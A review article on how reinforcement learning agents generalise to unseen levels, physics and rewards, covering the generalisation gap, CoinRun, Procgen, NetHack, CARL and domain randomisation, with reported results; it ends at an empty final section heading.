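# Generalisation of reinforcement learning agents to new dynamics and rewards: benchmarks, techniques and results

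## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Such agents can beat people at various Atari video games. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list self-driving cars, robots and medical treatment among the uses researchers hope for.

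An agent generalises if it also does well in environments it did not train in, such as a new level of the same game, an unfamiliar street, or a robot arm with a heavier load. Many agents do not generalise. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can master ten levels of a video game and then fail badly on the eleventh, which a person would play without trouble.

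### A corridor with a prize at one end

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to follow by hand. Five squares form a column. The agent starts in one of the middle three (here numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the top) and can move up or down. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom square.

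The *state* is the square the agent stands on. The *transition function*, or dynamics, is the rule that gives the next state after an action; here "down" from square 2 always leads to square 3. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the 1 and the 0s. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each state. The states, actions, transition function and reward function make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an environment.

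The agent aims for a high *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the prize earns 1 from square 3, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.81 from square 1. With γ = 1, an agent that took extra steps in the middle would earn as much as one that went straight to the prize.

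*Q-learning* is a value-based method: the agent learns what its actions are worth and derives its policy from that. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a), the Q-value, of the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each move, with reward r and new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′. Murphy sets η to 1 and starts every estimate at 0. In the first episode the agent learns only that "down" from square 3 is worth 1. In the second it steps from square 2 to square 3 and records 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for that move, and in the third it records 0.81 for the move from square 1. To keep exploring, the agent takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest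 Q-value. A table of estimates is enough for five squares, but for game screens *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced the table with a neural network. It trained the network on randomly sampled memories of past moves, because consecutive frames are so similar that learning from them in order is inefficient.

*Proximal Policy Optimization*, or PPO, is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. The agent plays for a while with its current policy and then estimates the *advantage* of each action it took: how much better that action is than the policy's average from the same state. Take an agent that tosses a coin in every square. Its expected return from square 2 is about 0.38. Stepping down first and tossing coins afterwards is worth about 0.60, so "down" has an advantage of roughly 0.22, and PPO makes it more likely.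 Because the method passes over the same batch of experience several times, it could easily push the policy too far on thin evidence. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, guard against this with a clipped objective, which the method averages over the batch and maximises:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

A is the advantage, ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is typically 0.2. If "down" had probability 0.5, the objective stops rising once the new probability passes 0.6. The agent then collects fresh experience and starts again. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit on the update.

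Both methods raise the return in the corridor where the agent happens to be. Neither formula contains anything about other corridors.

### What can differ from one environment to the next

Generalisation requires a family of environments, which Kirk and colleagues represent as a *contextual MDP*, a concept from Hallak and colleagues (2015). Each episode begins with a context c drawn from a probability distribution. The context may be the random seed that generates a game level, or a list of parameters such as friction and mass, and it stays fixed until the episode ends. Formally, the full state is a pair (s, c), and the transition function gives probability zero to any transition that would change c. Everything else about the MDP may depend on c, apart from the set of actions. Each individual context defines an ordinary MDP, such as a single game level.

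The context can change the start state, the appearance of the world, the dynamics or the reward. Kirk and colleagues illustrate all four with a self-driving car. The car may set off in a different city, its cameras may record the same street at dusk, the same braking may stop it in a different place on a different road surface, or a new destination may change which journey counts as success. Several older research topics are special cases. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that when the context changes the reward, the problem is multi-goal reinforcement learning, and when it changes the dynamics or the visual input, the problem is moving a robot's policy from simulation to reality.

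The survey classifies Procgen, a popular suite of 16 games that generates its levels from seeds, as varying only the start state and the appearance. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that the seed sets each level's layout, its look, and the starting positions of characters and objects. By convention, the walls are part of the state, so a new layout does not count as a change of dynamics. A step to the right that used to work may now run into a wall, but the rule that walls block movement has not changed.

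In the Procgen game BossFight, the seed also sets the boss's health and the number of rounds (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*), and a boss that survives more hits is arguably a small change of dynamics. Still, a good Procgen score is mostly evidence of generalisation to new layouts and appearances, and only weak evidence of generalisation to new physics and goals.

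Benchmarks vary the state and appearance of environments more often than the reward and dynamics. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to engineering, since it is easier to redraw or rearrange a scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics, and a changing reward requires some way of telling the agent its current goal.

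How well an agent can generalise depends partly on whether it can observe the context. Suppose the prize in the corridor is at the top in half of all episodes and at the bottom in the other half, and the agent cannot see which. Either exit ends the episode, so no policy can find the prize more than half the time. If the agent can see a sign that points to the prize, one policy solves both cases.

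Hidden dynamics are less of a problem, because an agent with a memory can learn about them during an episode. If its car skids at the first corner, it can use what it learned about the road at the second. Kirk and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on the whole history of the episode, not just the latest observation. They also warn that an agent trained in simulation could read the exact friction value, which it usually cannot do in the real world, so a policy that relies on that value may be of little use there. *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports that one group nonetheless built a version of Dreamer, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment, that receives the context as an input, after finding that the original generalised weakly to new contexts.

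### The zero-shot problem

With contexts in hand, the problem itself is short to state. Choose a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The agent may interact with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps. The objective is the expected return on the test contexts:

J(π) = average over test contexts c of the return of policy π in c

"Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training in the test contexts before it is evaluated there. It can only maximise return on the training contexts, but the experimenter measures its performance on the test contexts, which the agent cannot optimise directly.

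The difficulty of a test depends on where its contexts come from. Suppose a simulated car trains on roads with friction between 0.3 and 0.7. A test at 0.5, if the car never trained on that exact value, is still inside the training distribution (interpolation). A test at 0.1, which is slippery like ice, is outside it (extrapolation). *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses separate sets of contexts for training, for tests inside the distribution and for tests outside it. Kirk and colleagues call an intermediate case combinatorial interpolation, where the test combines familiar values in a new way. For example, a car that trained with a light load on slippery roads and a heavy load on dry ones might be tested with a heavy load on a slippery road.

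Seeds don't allow this finer control over factors such as friction or the number of enemies, so in a purely seed-generated game the experimenter can choose only how many levels to train on. A test inside the training distribution can still be hard. In an example from Weltevrede and colleagues, a small grid world has a different background colour in the test than in training. The colours may all come from one distribution, but no action the agent takes in training can change the background to the new colour, so the agent has met none of the test states before.

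The definition does not guarantee that the problem has a solution. If "up" and "down" swap meanings in the test corridors and the agent is not told, an agent without memory that learned the original corridor perfectly will walk away from the prize every time. Success always depends on some assumption about what the training and test contexts have in common. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that a method which helps with one kind of change may hurt with another, and that claims about improving "generalisation" are underspecified unless they name the kind of change.

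### The generalisation gap and a random agent's perfect score

Researchers often summarise the outcome of such a test with the *generalisation gap*. Write R for the expected return of a policy π over a set of contexts. Then:

gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the same difference generalisation error. A large gap is a sign of *overfitting*, which means the agent has learned things that hold only in its training environments. The following numbers are invented, for a game with a highest possible return of 10 and training and test levels from the same generator.

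| Agent (invented figures) | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the training levels | 9.6 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Learns to play the game | 8.4 | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| Presses buttons at random | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The gap separates the first two agents well, even though the memorising agent has the better training score. But judged by the gap alone, the third agent is the best, because it has learned nothing and plays equally badly everywhere. Similarly, a technique can narrow the gap merely by making an agent worse at its training levels, without improving its test score. If the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels, the gap can even be negative.

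Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods primarily by test return, with the generalisation gap as a supplement. They suggest using the gap to break ties, or when a user cares more about avoiding an unexpected drop in performance after training than about the highest average. That seems right, as long as the training and test returns are also reported, because a gap of 0.5 means something different when returns are around 8.4 than when they are around 1.8. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, goes further and argues that every gap should be interpreted relative to the measured return of a random policy on the same levels.

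### Why Atari scores could not show the problem

If the training and test contexts are identical, the generalisation gap is zero whatever the agent has learned. For years, researchers normally tested agents this way. On the standard benchmark, a collection of Atari 2600 games called the Arcade Learning Environment, they trained an agent on a game and reported its score on that same game.

Almost all Atari games are deterministic, which made matters worse. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that a game always starts in the same state and the same sequence of button presses always leads to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence and ignoring the screen. The paper demonstrates this with the Brute, an algorithm that records every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one found so far and occasionally deviates at random to look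 for a better one. On Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for a deep Q-network. It did much worse than the network on three of the five games compared, but in an earlier study with a different protocol it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The paper's remedy is "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at each step instead of executing the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while the deep Q-network's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Sticky actions therefore expose an agent that plays from memory without looking at the screen, but not one that looks at the screen and knows only the screens of this particular game. Cobbe and colleagues consider such fixes superficial because the agent still meets nearly identical states. They imitated the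 Atari set-up by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and the agents' apparent progress almost vanished when the levels came in random order.

Testing agents in the same environments they were trained in also affected which methods researchers used. Supervised learning, where separate test data is standard, has long relied on regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Reinforcement learning researchers made little use of it. Cobbe and colleagues suggested in 2018 that this was because regularisation brings no visible benefit when the training and test environments are the same. Kirk and colleagues argue that testing on unseen seeds should become the default across reinforcement learning, with testing on the training environments treated as a special case.

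### Neighbouring problems

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as the logs of human drivers, without acting during training. Q-learning can in principle use such data, since its update does not depend on how the action was chosen. But an offline agent cannot test actions for itself, and its failures in a new environment may come from situations or actions missing from the data. In *online* reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own experience, so how it explores affects what it can learn.

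Other research lets the agent train further once it reaches the new environment. Transfer learning generally assumes some extra training there, as do many forms of meta-learning, in which the agent practises learning new tasks quickly. Continual learning presents a stream of changing tasks with no final test. In practice, the difference between these settings and zero-shot evaluation can be small. A benchmark based on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* used separate training and test levels but allowed a million steps of further training on the test levels, whereas Cobbe and colleagues allowed none in their own game, CoinRun. An agent that uses its memory to adjust to a slippery road within one episode still counts as zero-shot.

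The zero-shot score also matters for agents that will keep learning, because they have to act in a new environment before they have adapted to it. A self-driving car, for example, has to complete its first drive in a new city without any experience of driving there. *Before We Adapt* studies zero-shot performance in this setting, examining what limits an agent's reuse of its existing knowledge when the physics or the observations change.

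## Tests on unseen game levels

Zero-shot tests are easy to create with computer games. When a game generates its levels from seeds, experimenters can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others, using as many of each as they need. From 2018 onwards, several research groups did this to find out how much of a good training score came from memorising the training levels.

### The 2018 studies

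Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze game they could control completely. The agent moves around a grid with five objects on it. Two are worth +1 each, two are worth −1 each, and the fifth, a key, is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent that has not taken the key after 200 steps loses a point. The best possible return is therefore 2.1 in every maze. The random seed sets the positions of the objects and any inner walls, and the agent's starting position. The easiest version is an empty 9 × 9 room, and the hardest is a 13 × 13 network of tunnels.

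The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on mazes from a separate pool of seeds. These are the returns in the empty room, averaged over the three agents with the best training results:

| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
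| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training return is perfect in every row, so readers cannot use it to tell the agent that fails in new mazes from the one that plays them perfectly.

The random-reward columns come from a second experiment, which isolates memory. The researchers reversed the reward of each object in each training maze with probability one half. The seed fixes the outcome, so a diamond that is harmful in maze 37 is harmful on every visit, but its value there can't be used to predict the value of diamonds in other mazes. An agent can score well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents did this almost perfectly for 1,000 mazes, and with 10,000 their return was still 1.2, whereas an untrained agent's expected return is negative.

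The two experiments show that a network that can memorise its training mazes will not necessarily do so. The agents trained on 1,000 normal mazes could have memorised them too, but they learned something that earned 2.0 out of 2.1 in unseen mazes. Agents trained on only 10 mazes learned nothing that worked as well there.

Zhang and colleagues also found that sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, did not expose agents that had memorised their training mazes. Agents trained on 10 mazes kept their high returns in those mazes. In one recorded episode, the game pushed an agent off its route twice in a row, but the agent steered back and collected the full reward. In an unseen tunnel maze, the same agent took one nearby object and then spent the rest of its 200 steps stuck in a corner, often walking into walls. The paper describes what it had learned as a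 "soft" lookup table, one that also works a step or two away from the remembered positions. Starting this agent far from its usual place in a familiar maze did expose it, but in the empty-room experiments, overfitted agents kept high scores even from random starting points. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate test levels even for games that are already noisy.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in remakes of commercial arcade games. In its version of *Zelda*, the player fetches a key and leaves through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. An agent trained on one human-designed level averaged 6.97 points out of 8 on that level. It averaged between −0.58 and 0.07 on the four other human-designed levels, and did worse than an agent choosing actions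 at random on three of them. Training on four levels at once raised the average on the fifth to only 1.91.

Justesen and colleagues then generated a new level for every training episode. In *Zelda*, agents trained this way scored an average of 4.38 out of 6.87 on new generated levels. In *Frogs*, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents that trained on levels of full difficulty learned nothing. When the researchers instead raised the difficulty slightly after each win and lowered it slightly after each loss, the agent won 57% of new generated levels at full difficulty, but it never won any of the five human-designed levels. One of those has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. They could not fully explain the failures on the other four. In *Solarfox*, agents trained on generated levels did about as well on the human-designed ones. An agent can evidently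 overfit to a level generator as well as to particular levels, and a test that uses the same generator cannot detect this.

Levels designed by people avoid that problem, but there are few of them. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) collected 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held out 11 for testing. An agent earns 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. A PPO agent trained on the other 47 levels together averaged about 5,084 points on them at the end of training, so it had not mastered even those. Its zero-shot score on the test levels barely rose after the first few million steps, although training went on for hundreds of millions.

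The official Sonic score is an average over the million steps of practice that agents get on each test level. The jointly trained PPO agent scored 3,128, about twice the 1,489 of a PPO agent that started from scratch, so its earlier training helped. But Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning, scored 2,749 with no earlier training. Human players, after two hours on the training levels, averaged 7,438 over an hour on each test level.

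### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues thought earlier experiments had used too few training levels. They designed CoinRun so that existing algorithms could master it given enough training levels and time, which meant a poor test score would suggest overfitting rather than an impossible game. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with pits, saws and moving enemies in between. Touching an obstacle is fatal. The coin is the only reward, and the episode ends when the agent dies, reaches the coin or has taken 1,000 steps.

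Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unbounded supply. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and measured each score over 10,000 episodes. They estimated that an episode lasted 100 steps on average, so an agent with 100 levels played each one roughly 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 160 times. The ninth agent met about two million different levels, nearly all of them once.

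The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the coin, for a small network with three convolutional layers and for a larger one:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Larger network, training | Larger network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
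| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

On CoinRun, the small network overfits substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. The gap between its training and test performance is still about 12 points at 4,000 levels and 1.7 points at 16,000. The larger network's gap falls below 2 points with a quarter as many levels. The number of training levels needed therefore depends on the network, and also on regularisation.

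After training on only 100 CoinRun levels, an agent solved 67% of unseen levels, but an agent could probably solve a good part of these without reacting to the level at all. When Cobbe and colleagues later included CoinRun in Procgen, they also trained an agent that could not see the screen, and it earned half the maximum reward. The comparison is rough because the later version is harder, as it no longer displays the character's speed.

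The same paper has two more games, both of which require memory. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap did not close until it had 128,000 training mazes. An agent can therefore need about ten times as many levels for one game as for another that a person would find about equally simple. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied the same question in continuous control, and Cobbe and colleagues report that generalisation improved there too with more training seeds.

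### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. The small CoinRun network follows this pattern up to 8,000 levels. In the third game, CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell and then rose as levels were added. The agent in this game explores a larger level to collect several coins, and each agent trained for two billion steps. With 100 levels, the training score was 14.0 and the test score was 2.2. With 1,600 levels, the training score was 10.4 and the test score was 8.9. With unlimited levels, both were close to 16, so the agent that never saw a level twice scored higher in training than the agent that could memorise all 100 of its levels.

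Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training score to an implicit curriculum. A generator produces easy and hard levels in no particular order. An untrained agent finds rewards only by accident, mostly on easy levels. If what it learns there also works elsewhere, it gets far enough into the harder levels to find and learn from their rewards too. A small training set has fewer levels that help the agent progress to harder ones, and the agent can memorise each level separately. As the set grows, memorising becomes impractical and the training score falls. The score rises again once there are enough levels for general skills to develop.

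This is an interpretation of the curves, but other experiments fit it. In *Frogs*, agents trained only on full-difficulty levels never began to learn, but agents that started with easy levels did. Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level from each of eight Procgen games, choosing levels where a random agent almost never finds a reward. After 200 million steps of training on that level alone, PPO had an average return of zero in all eight games. A typical level is surely easier than these, but a game that PPO can learn from many levels may still be impossible for it to learn from one.

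### Procgen

CoinRun, RandomMazes and CoinRun-Platforms are too few games to support general conclusions. Procgen has 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. In BigFish, the agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In Heist, it collects coloured keys to open the locks in a maze, and in Plunder, it fires at enemy ships but not friendly ones. All the games use the same 15 actions and show the agent a 64 × 64 colour image, so researchers can run one training program on the whole suite.

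Cobbe and colleagues set out two standard protocols for measuring generalisation. In both, an agent trains on a limited number of levels of a game, then plays levels from the full distribution with no further training. The hard protocol uses 500 training levels and 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The easy protocol uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and takes about 3 hours. "Hard" and "easy" refer to the generator's settings, and individual levels vary a great deal within each.

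To average across games, the protocol rescales each game's return R:

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. R_max is the highest return achievable in practice. For two games, the researchers took R_max from a PPO agent trained for eight billion steps. In the hard version of Maze, R_min is 4 and R_max is 10, so an agent with an average return of 7 gets a normalised score of 0.5.

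Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels raised the training score too, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. In some games the gap was small with 500 levels only because the agents also played badly in training.

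Measuring a whole curve for every new method would take too much compute, so Cobbe and colleagues set the standard test at 500 levels, near the point where generalisation begins to take effect. This makes the test sensitive to improvements. However, it also means that a standard Procgen result shows how well an agent learns from few levels, and a technique that helps with 500 may be of little use to an agent that has 100,000.

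### A fixed sequence of levels

The Procgen experiment that imitated Atari presented levels in a fixed order. Every episode began on level 1, moved to the next level each time the agent completed one, and ended at the first failure. The sequence was endless in principle, but agents rarely got past level 20 in any game. Their scores climbed during training, and in most games they became competent at the first several levels. The researchers then changed only the order, giving the agents a random sequence of levels in each test episode, and found that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

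Because the order is fixed, an agent can memorise the opening levels, which it replays in every episode, and can't reach later levels until it has passed the earlier ones. The agents trained on only about 20 levels, compared with 100 in the smallest ordinary training set, and spent much more of their training on the first few than on the rest. The result is consistent with what the other curves suggest for very small training sets. Many video games have this structure, so an agent's steady progress through one is weak evidence that it has learned to play.

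### Later suites

Procgen games are short and visually simple. Researchers have since developed or adopted several other procedurally generated environments that require more exploration and memory. Not all of them have separate test levels.

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds that users can adapt. The squares hold objects such as doors, keys, balls and boxes. *BabyAI* (2018), a project built on the library, notes that experimenters can often adjust the room size. According to *Rank the Episodes* (2021), most of the environments generate a new room for each episode, and a short text gives the agent its goal. Rewards are rare, so studies often use MiniGrid to test exploration.

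*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent has to find food and water, survive the night and make tools, and it can unlock 22 achievements. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 × 64 squares. The official score combines the success rates for the 22 achievements over all episodes in the first million training steps, with no separate test phase. Because every world is new, a good score requires some generalisation and cannot come from memorising routes. But the score includes the agent's early episodes, so it also depends on how fast the agent learns. Cobbe and colleagues had already warned that well-chosen training settings may speed up learning without improving generalisation. Some researchers separate the training and test worlds themselves. For example, *World Model Agents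 with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) pre-trained agents in a single Crafter world and then assessed them in random ones.

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a much larger game, with more than 50 generated dungeon levels and hundreds of kinds of monsters and items. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) ask researchers to report an average over 1,000 episodes on unseen seeds, with no limit on the training seeds. In their own experiment, they limited the training seeds and tested on 100 held-out seeds. The gap between training and test performance was narrow from about 1,000 training seeds. That is far fewer than some Procgen games require, but the agents only learned to play the opening stages competently on new seeds. Their best character averaged 748 points without an exploration bonus, while people who finish the game usually score at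 least in the hundreds of thousands.

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) adds elements of NetHack to Crafter. It has nine procedurally generated floors, 65 achievements and a standard budget of a billion steps. Matthews and colleagues consider MiniGrid and Procgen too simple for research on open-ended learning. They also found Crafter easy for an agent with enough experience. In their fast version of it, PPO reached 90% of the maximum return in 51 minutes on one GPU. The methods they tried on the full Craftax made little progress.

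| Suite | What changes between episodes | Separate test levels in the standard protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Layout, appearance, positions of objects and enemies | Yes, after training on 200 or 500 levels |
| MiniGrid | Room layout, object positions, sometimes the goal | No standard split; each study makes its own |
| Crafter | Terrain, resources, creatures | No; the score comes from training episodes |
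| NetHack | Dungeon, items, monsters, the player's character | Yes, 1,000 episodes on unseen seeds |
| Craftax | Nine floors and their contents, effects of potions | No; the score is the reward within a fixed number of steps |

### The same rules on every level

Testing on held-out levels shows whether an agent has memorised its training levels, but not whether it depends on something that is the same on every level. In nearly all of these games, that includes the physics and the goal. A CoinRun agent that completes 98% of new levels can handle new arrangements of platforms and enemies, but it has never had to jump under different gravity. Craftax is a partial exception. Its potions' effects change at random between episodes, so the agent has to find out by trial and error which colour heals and which harms.

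The generator adds its own regularities, as the human-designed *Frogs* levels showed. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward on every training and test level as one that always runs to the right. An experimenter can tell the two agents apart only by moving the coin.

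## Tests with changed physics, in simulation and on real robots

A new CoinRun level has different platforms and enemies, but a jump still carries the character just as far. To test how agents cope with different physics, researchers have to change the transition function. They mostly do this in small simulated control tasks, where they can give gravity, mass and friction different values in training and testing.

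### Six control tasks with adjustable physics

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) modified six standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar it drives a car up a hill, in Acrobot it swings up a two-link arm, and in Pendulum it holds a pendulum upright. HalfCheetah is a simulated walking robot with two legs, and Hopper is one with a single leg. Each task has two or three adjustable parameters, such as the robots' motor power, torso density and joint friction.

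Every task comes in three versions. The default version keeps the usual parameter values. The random version draws new values for each episode from a range around the default, and the extreme version draws them from two bands just outside that range. Hopper's joint friction, for example, is 0.8 in the default version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in the extreme version. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme version.

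They scored agents by how often they reached a concrete goal, such as walking 20 metres. Returns would have been harder to compare, because a heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses and therefore its reward. The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: agents trained on the default version and tested on the random one, agents trained on the default version and tested on the extreme one, and agents trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one.

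The study compared PPO and A2C, a related policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping, with and without two additions designed for generalisation. EPOpt aims for a robust policy. After a warm-up period, it plays 100 episodes with different parameters and updates the policy using only the worst 10%. RL² aims for a policy that adapts. It uses a recurrent network, which has a memory, and lets the memory carry over between two episodes in the same environment. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks and five runs:

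| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Without memory | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | Without memory | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Without memory | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Without memory | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

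Packer and colleagues overstate their main finding, that plain algorithms generalise better than specialised ones. EPOpt improved PPO's average on both measures, and PPO with EPOpt has the best interpolation score in the table. The improvement came from Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where actions are continuous; on the other three tasks, EPOpt made PPO worse. Most of the low scores belong to agents that never learned the default task. If an agent cannot walk at all, we cannot learn from it whether its training method would help it walk with a heavier torso. PPO with a recurrent network but without RL² did almost as badly as PPO with RL², so the network may explain part of RL²'s failure.

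There is stronger evidence for a more modest finding, that agents trained on varied physics, with no special mechanism, mostly succeed on new draws from the same range. They did worse outside the range, by an amount that depended on the task. A2C's extrapolation score on CartPole was still 94%, but on Hopper, PPO fell from 86% on the default task to 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation. Two of the three success rates in the extrapolation score come from agents trained on a single setting, so the score probably understates how well varied training works beyond its range.

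### Which parameters matter

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) built a larger collection, CARL, in *Contextualize Me*. It adds adjustable contexts to 20 existing environments, mostly physical control tasks, along with a Super Mario level generator and a task in which the agent designs RNA sequences. Of the 145 adjustable features, 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. The experimenter can set exactly how far the test lies from the training range, which isn't possible with random seeds.

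Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the ordinary Pendulum task with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy and Q-values together. They then changed one feature at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default value. Changing the range of starting angles or speeds made little difference. Changing gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulator's time step often ruined performance. The task was hard when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times the default and abruptly became easier above that.

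An agent may score low in such a sweep because some settings are too hard for any agent. Benjamins and colleagues checked for this on CartPole by drawing 64 pole lengths between half and one and a half times the standard length, then training one agent on all 64 and a separate specialist on each. The general agent, which could not observe the pole length, completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. Most of the settings were therefore solvable, and the difficulty was in solving them all with one policy.

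An obvious remedy is to add the context to the agent's observation. Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can depend on the context. In their experiments, seeing the context clearly helped a walking robot that moved through fluids of different viscosity, but it made no meaningful difference to the average score on Pendulum with varying length. When pole length and gravity both varied in CartPole, the agent that could not see them did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel out, so the agent does not need to know the values. No agent reliably handled new combinations of familiar values, let alone values outside the training range.

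### Domain randomisation

Roboticists call training on varied physics *domain randomisation*. The experimenter chooses some physical parameters and a range for each. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter, such as a friction of 0.42 and a mass 1.3 times the normal one, and keeps these values until the episode ends. The agent isn't told the values. The learning algorithm updates the policy on a batch of episodes with many different draws. A movement that works only at one friction value gets a low average reward, so training favours movements that work across the range.

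An agent without memory must respond the same way in a given state whatever the friction, which can lower its performance in every individual environment, as it did for the general CartPole agent. A wider training range makes this compromise harder, but a narrow one may leave out the conditions the agent will meet. The method also needs a simulator with adjustable parameters or many real environments to train in.

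### Inferring the physics from recent experience

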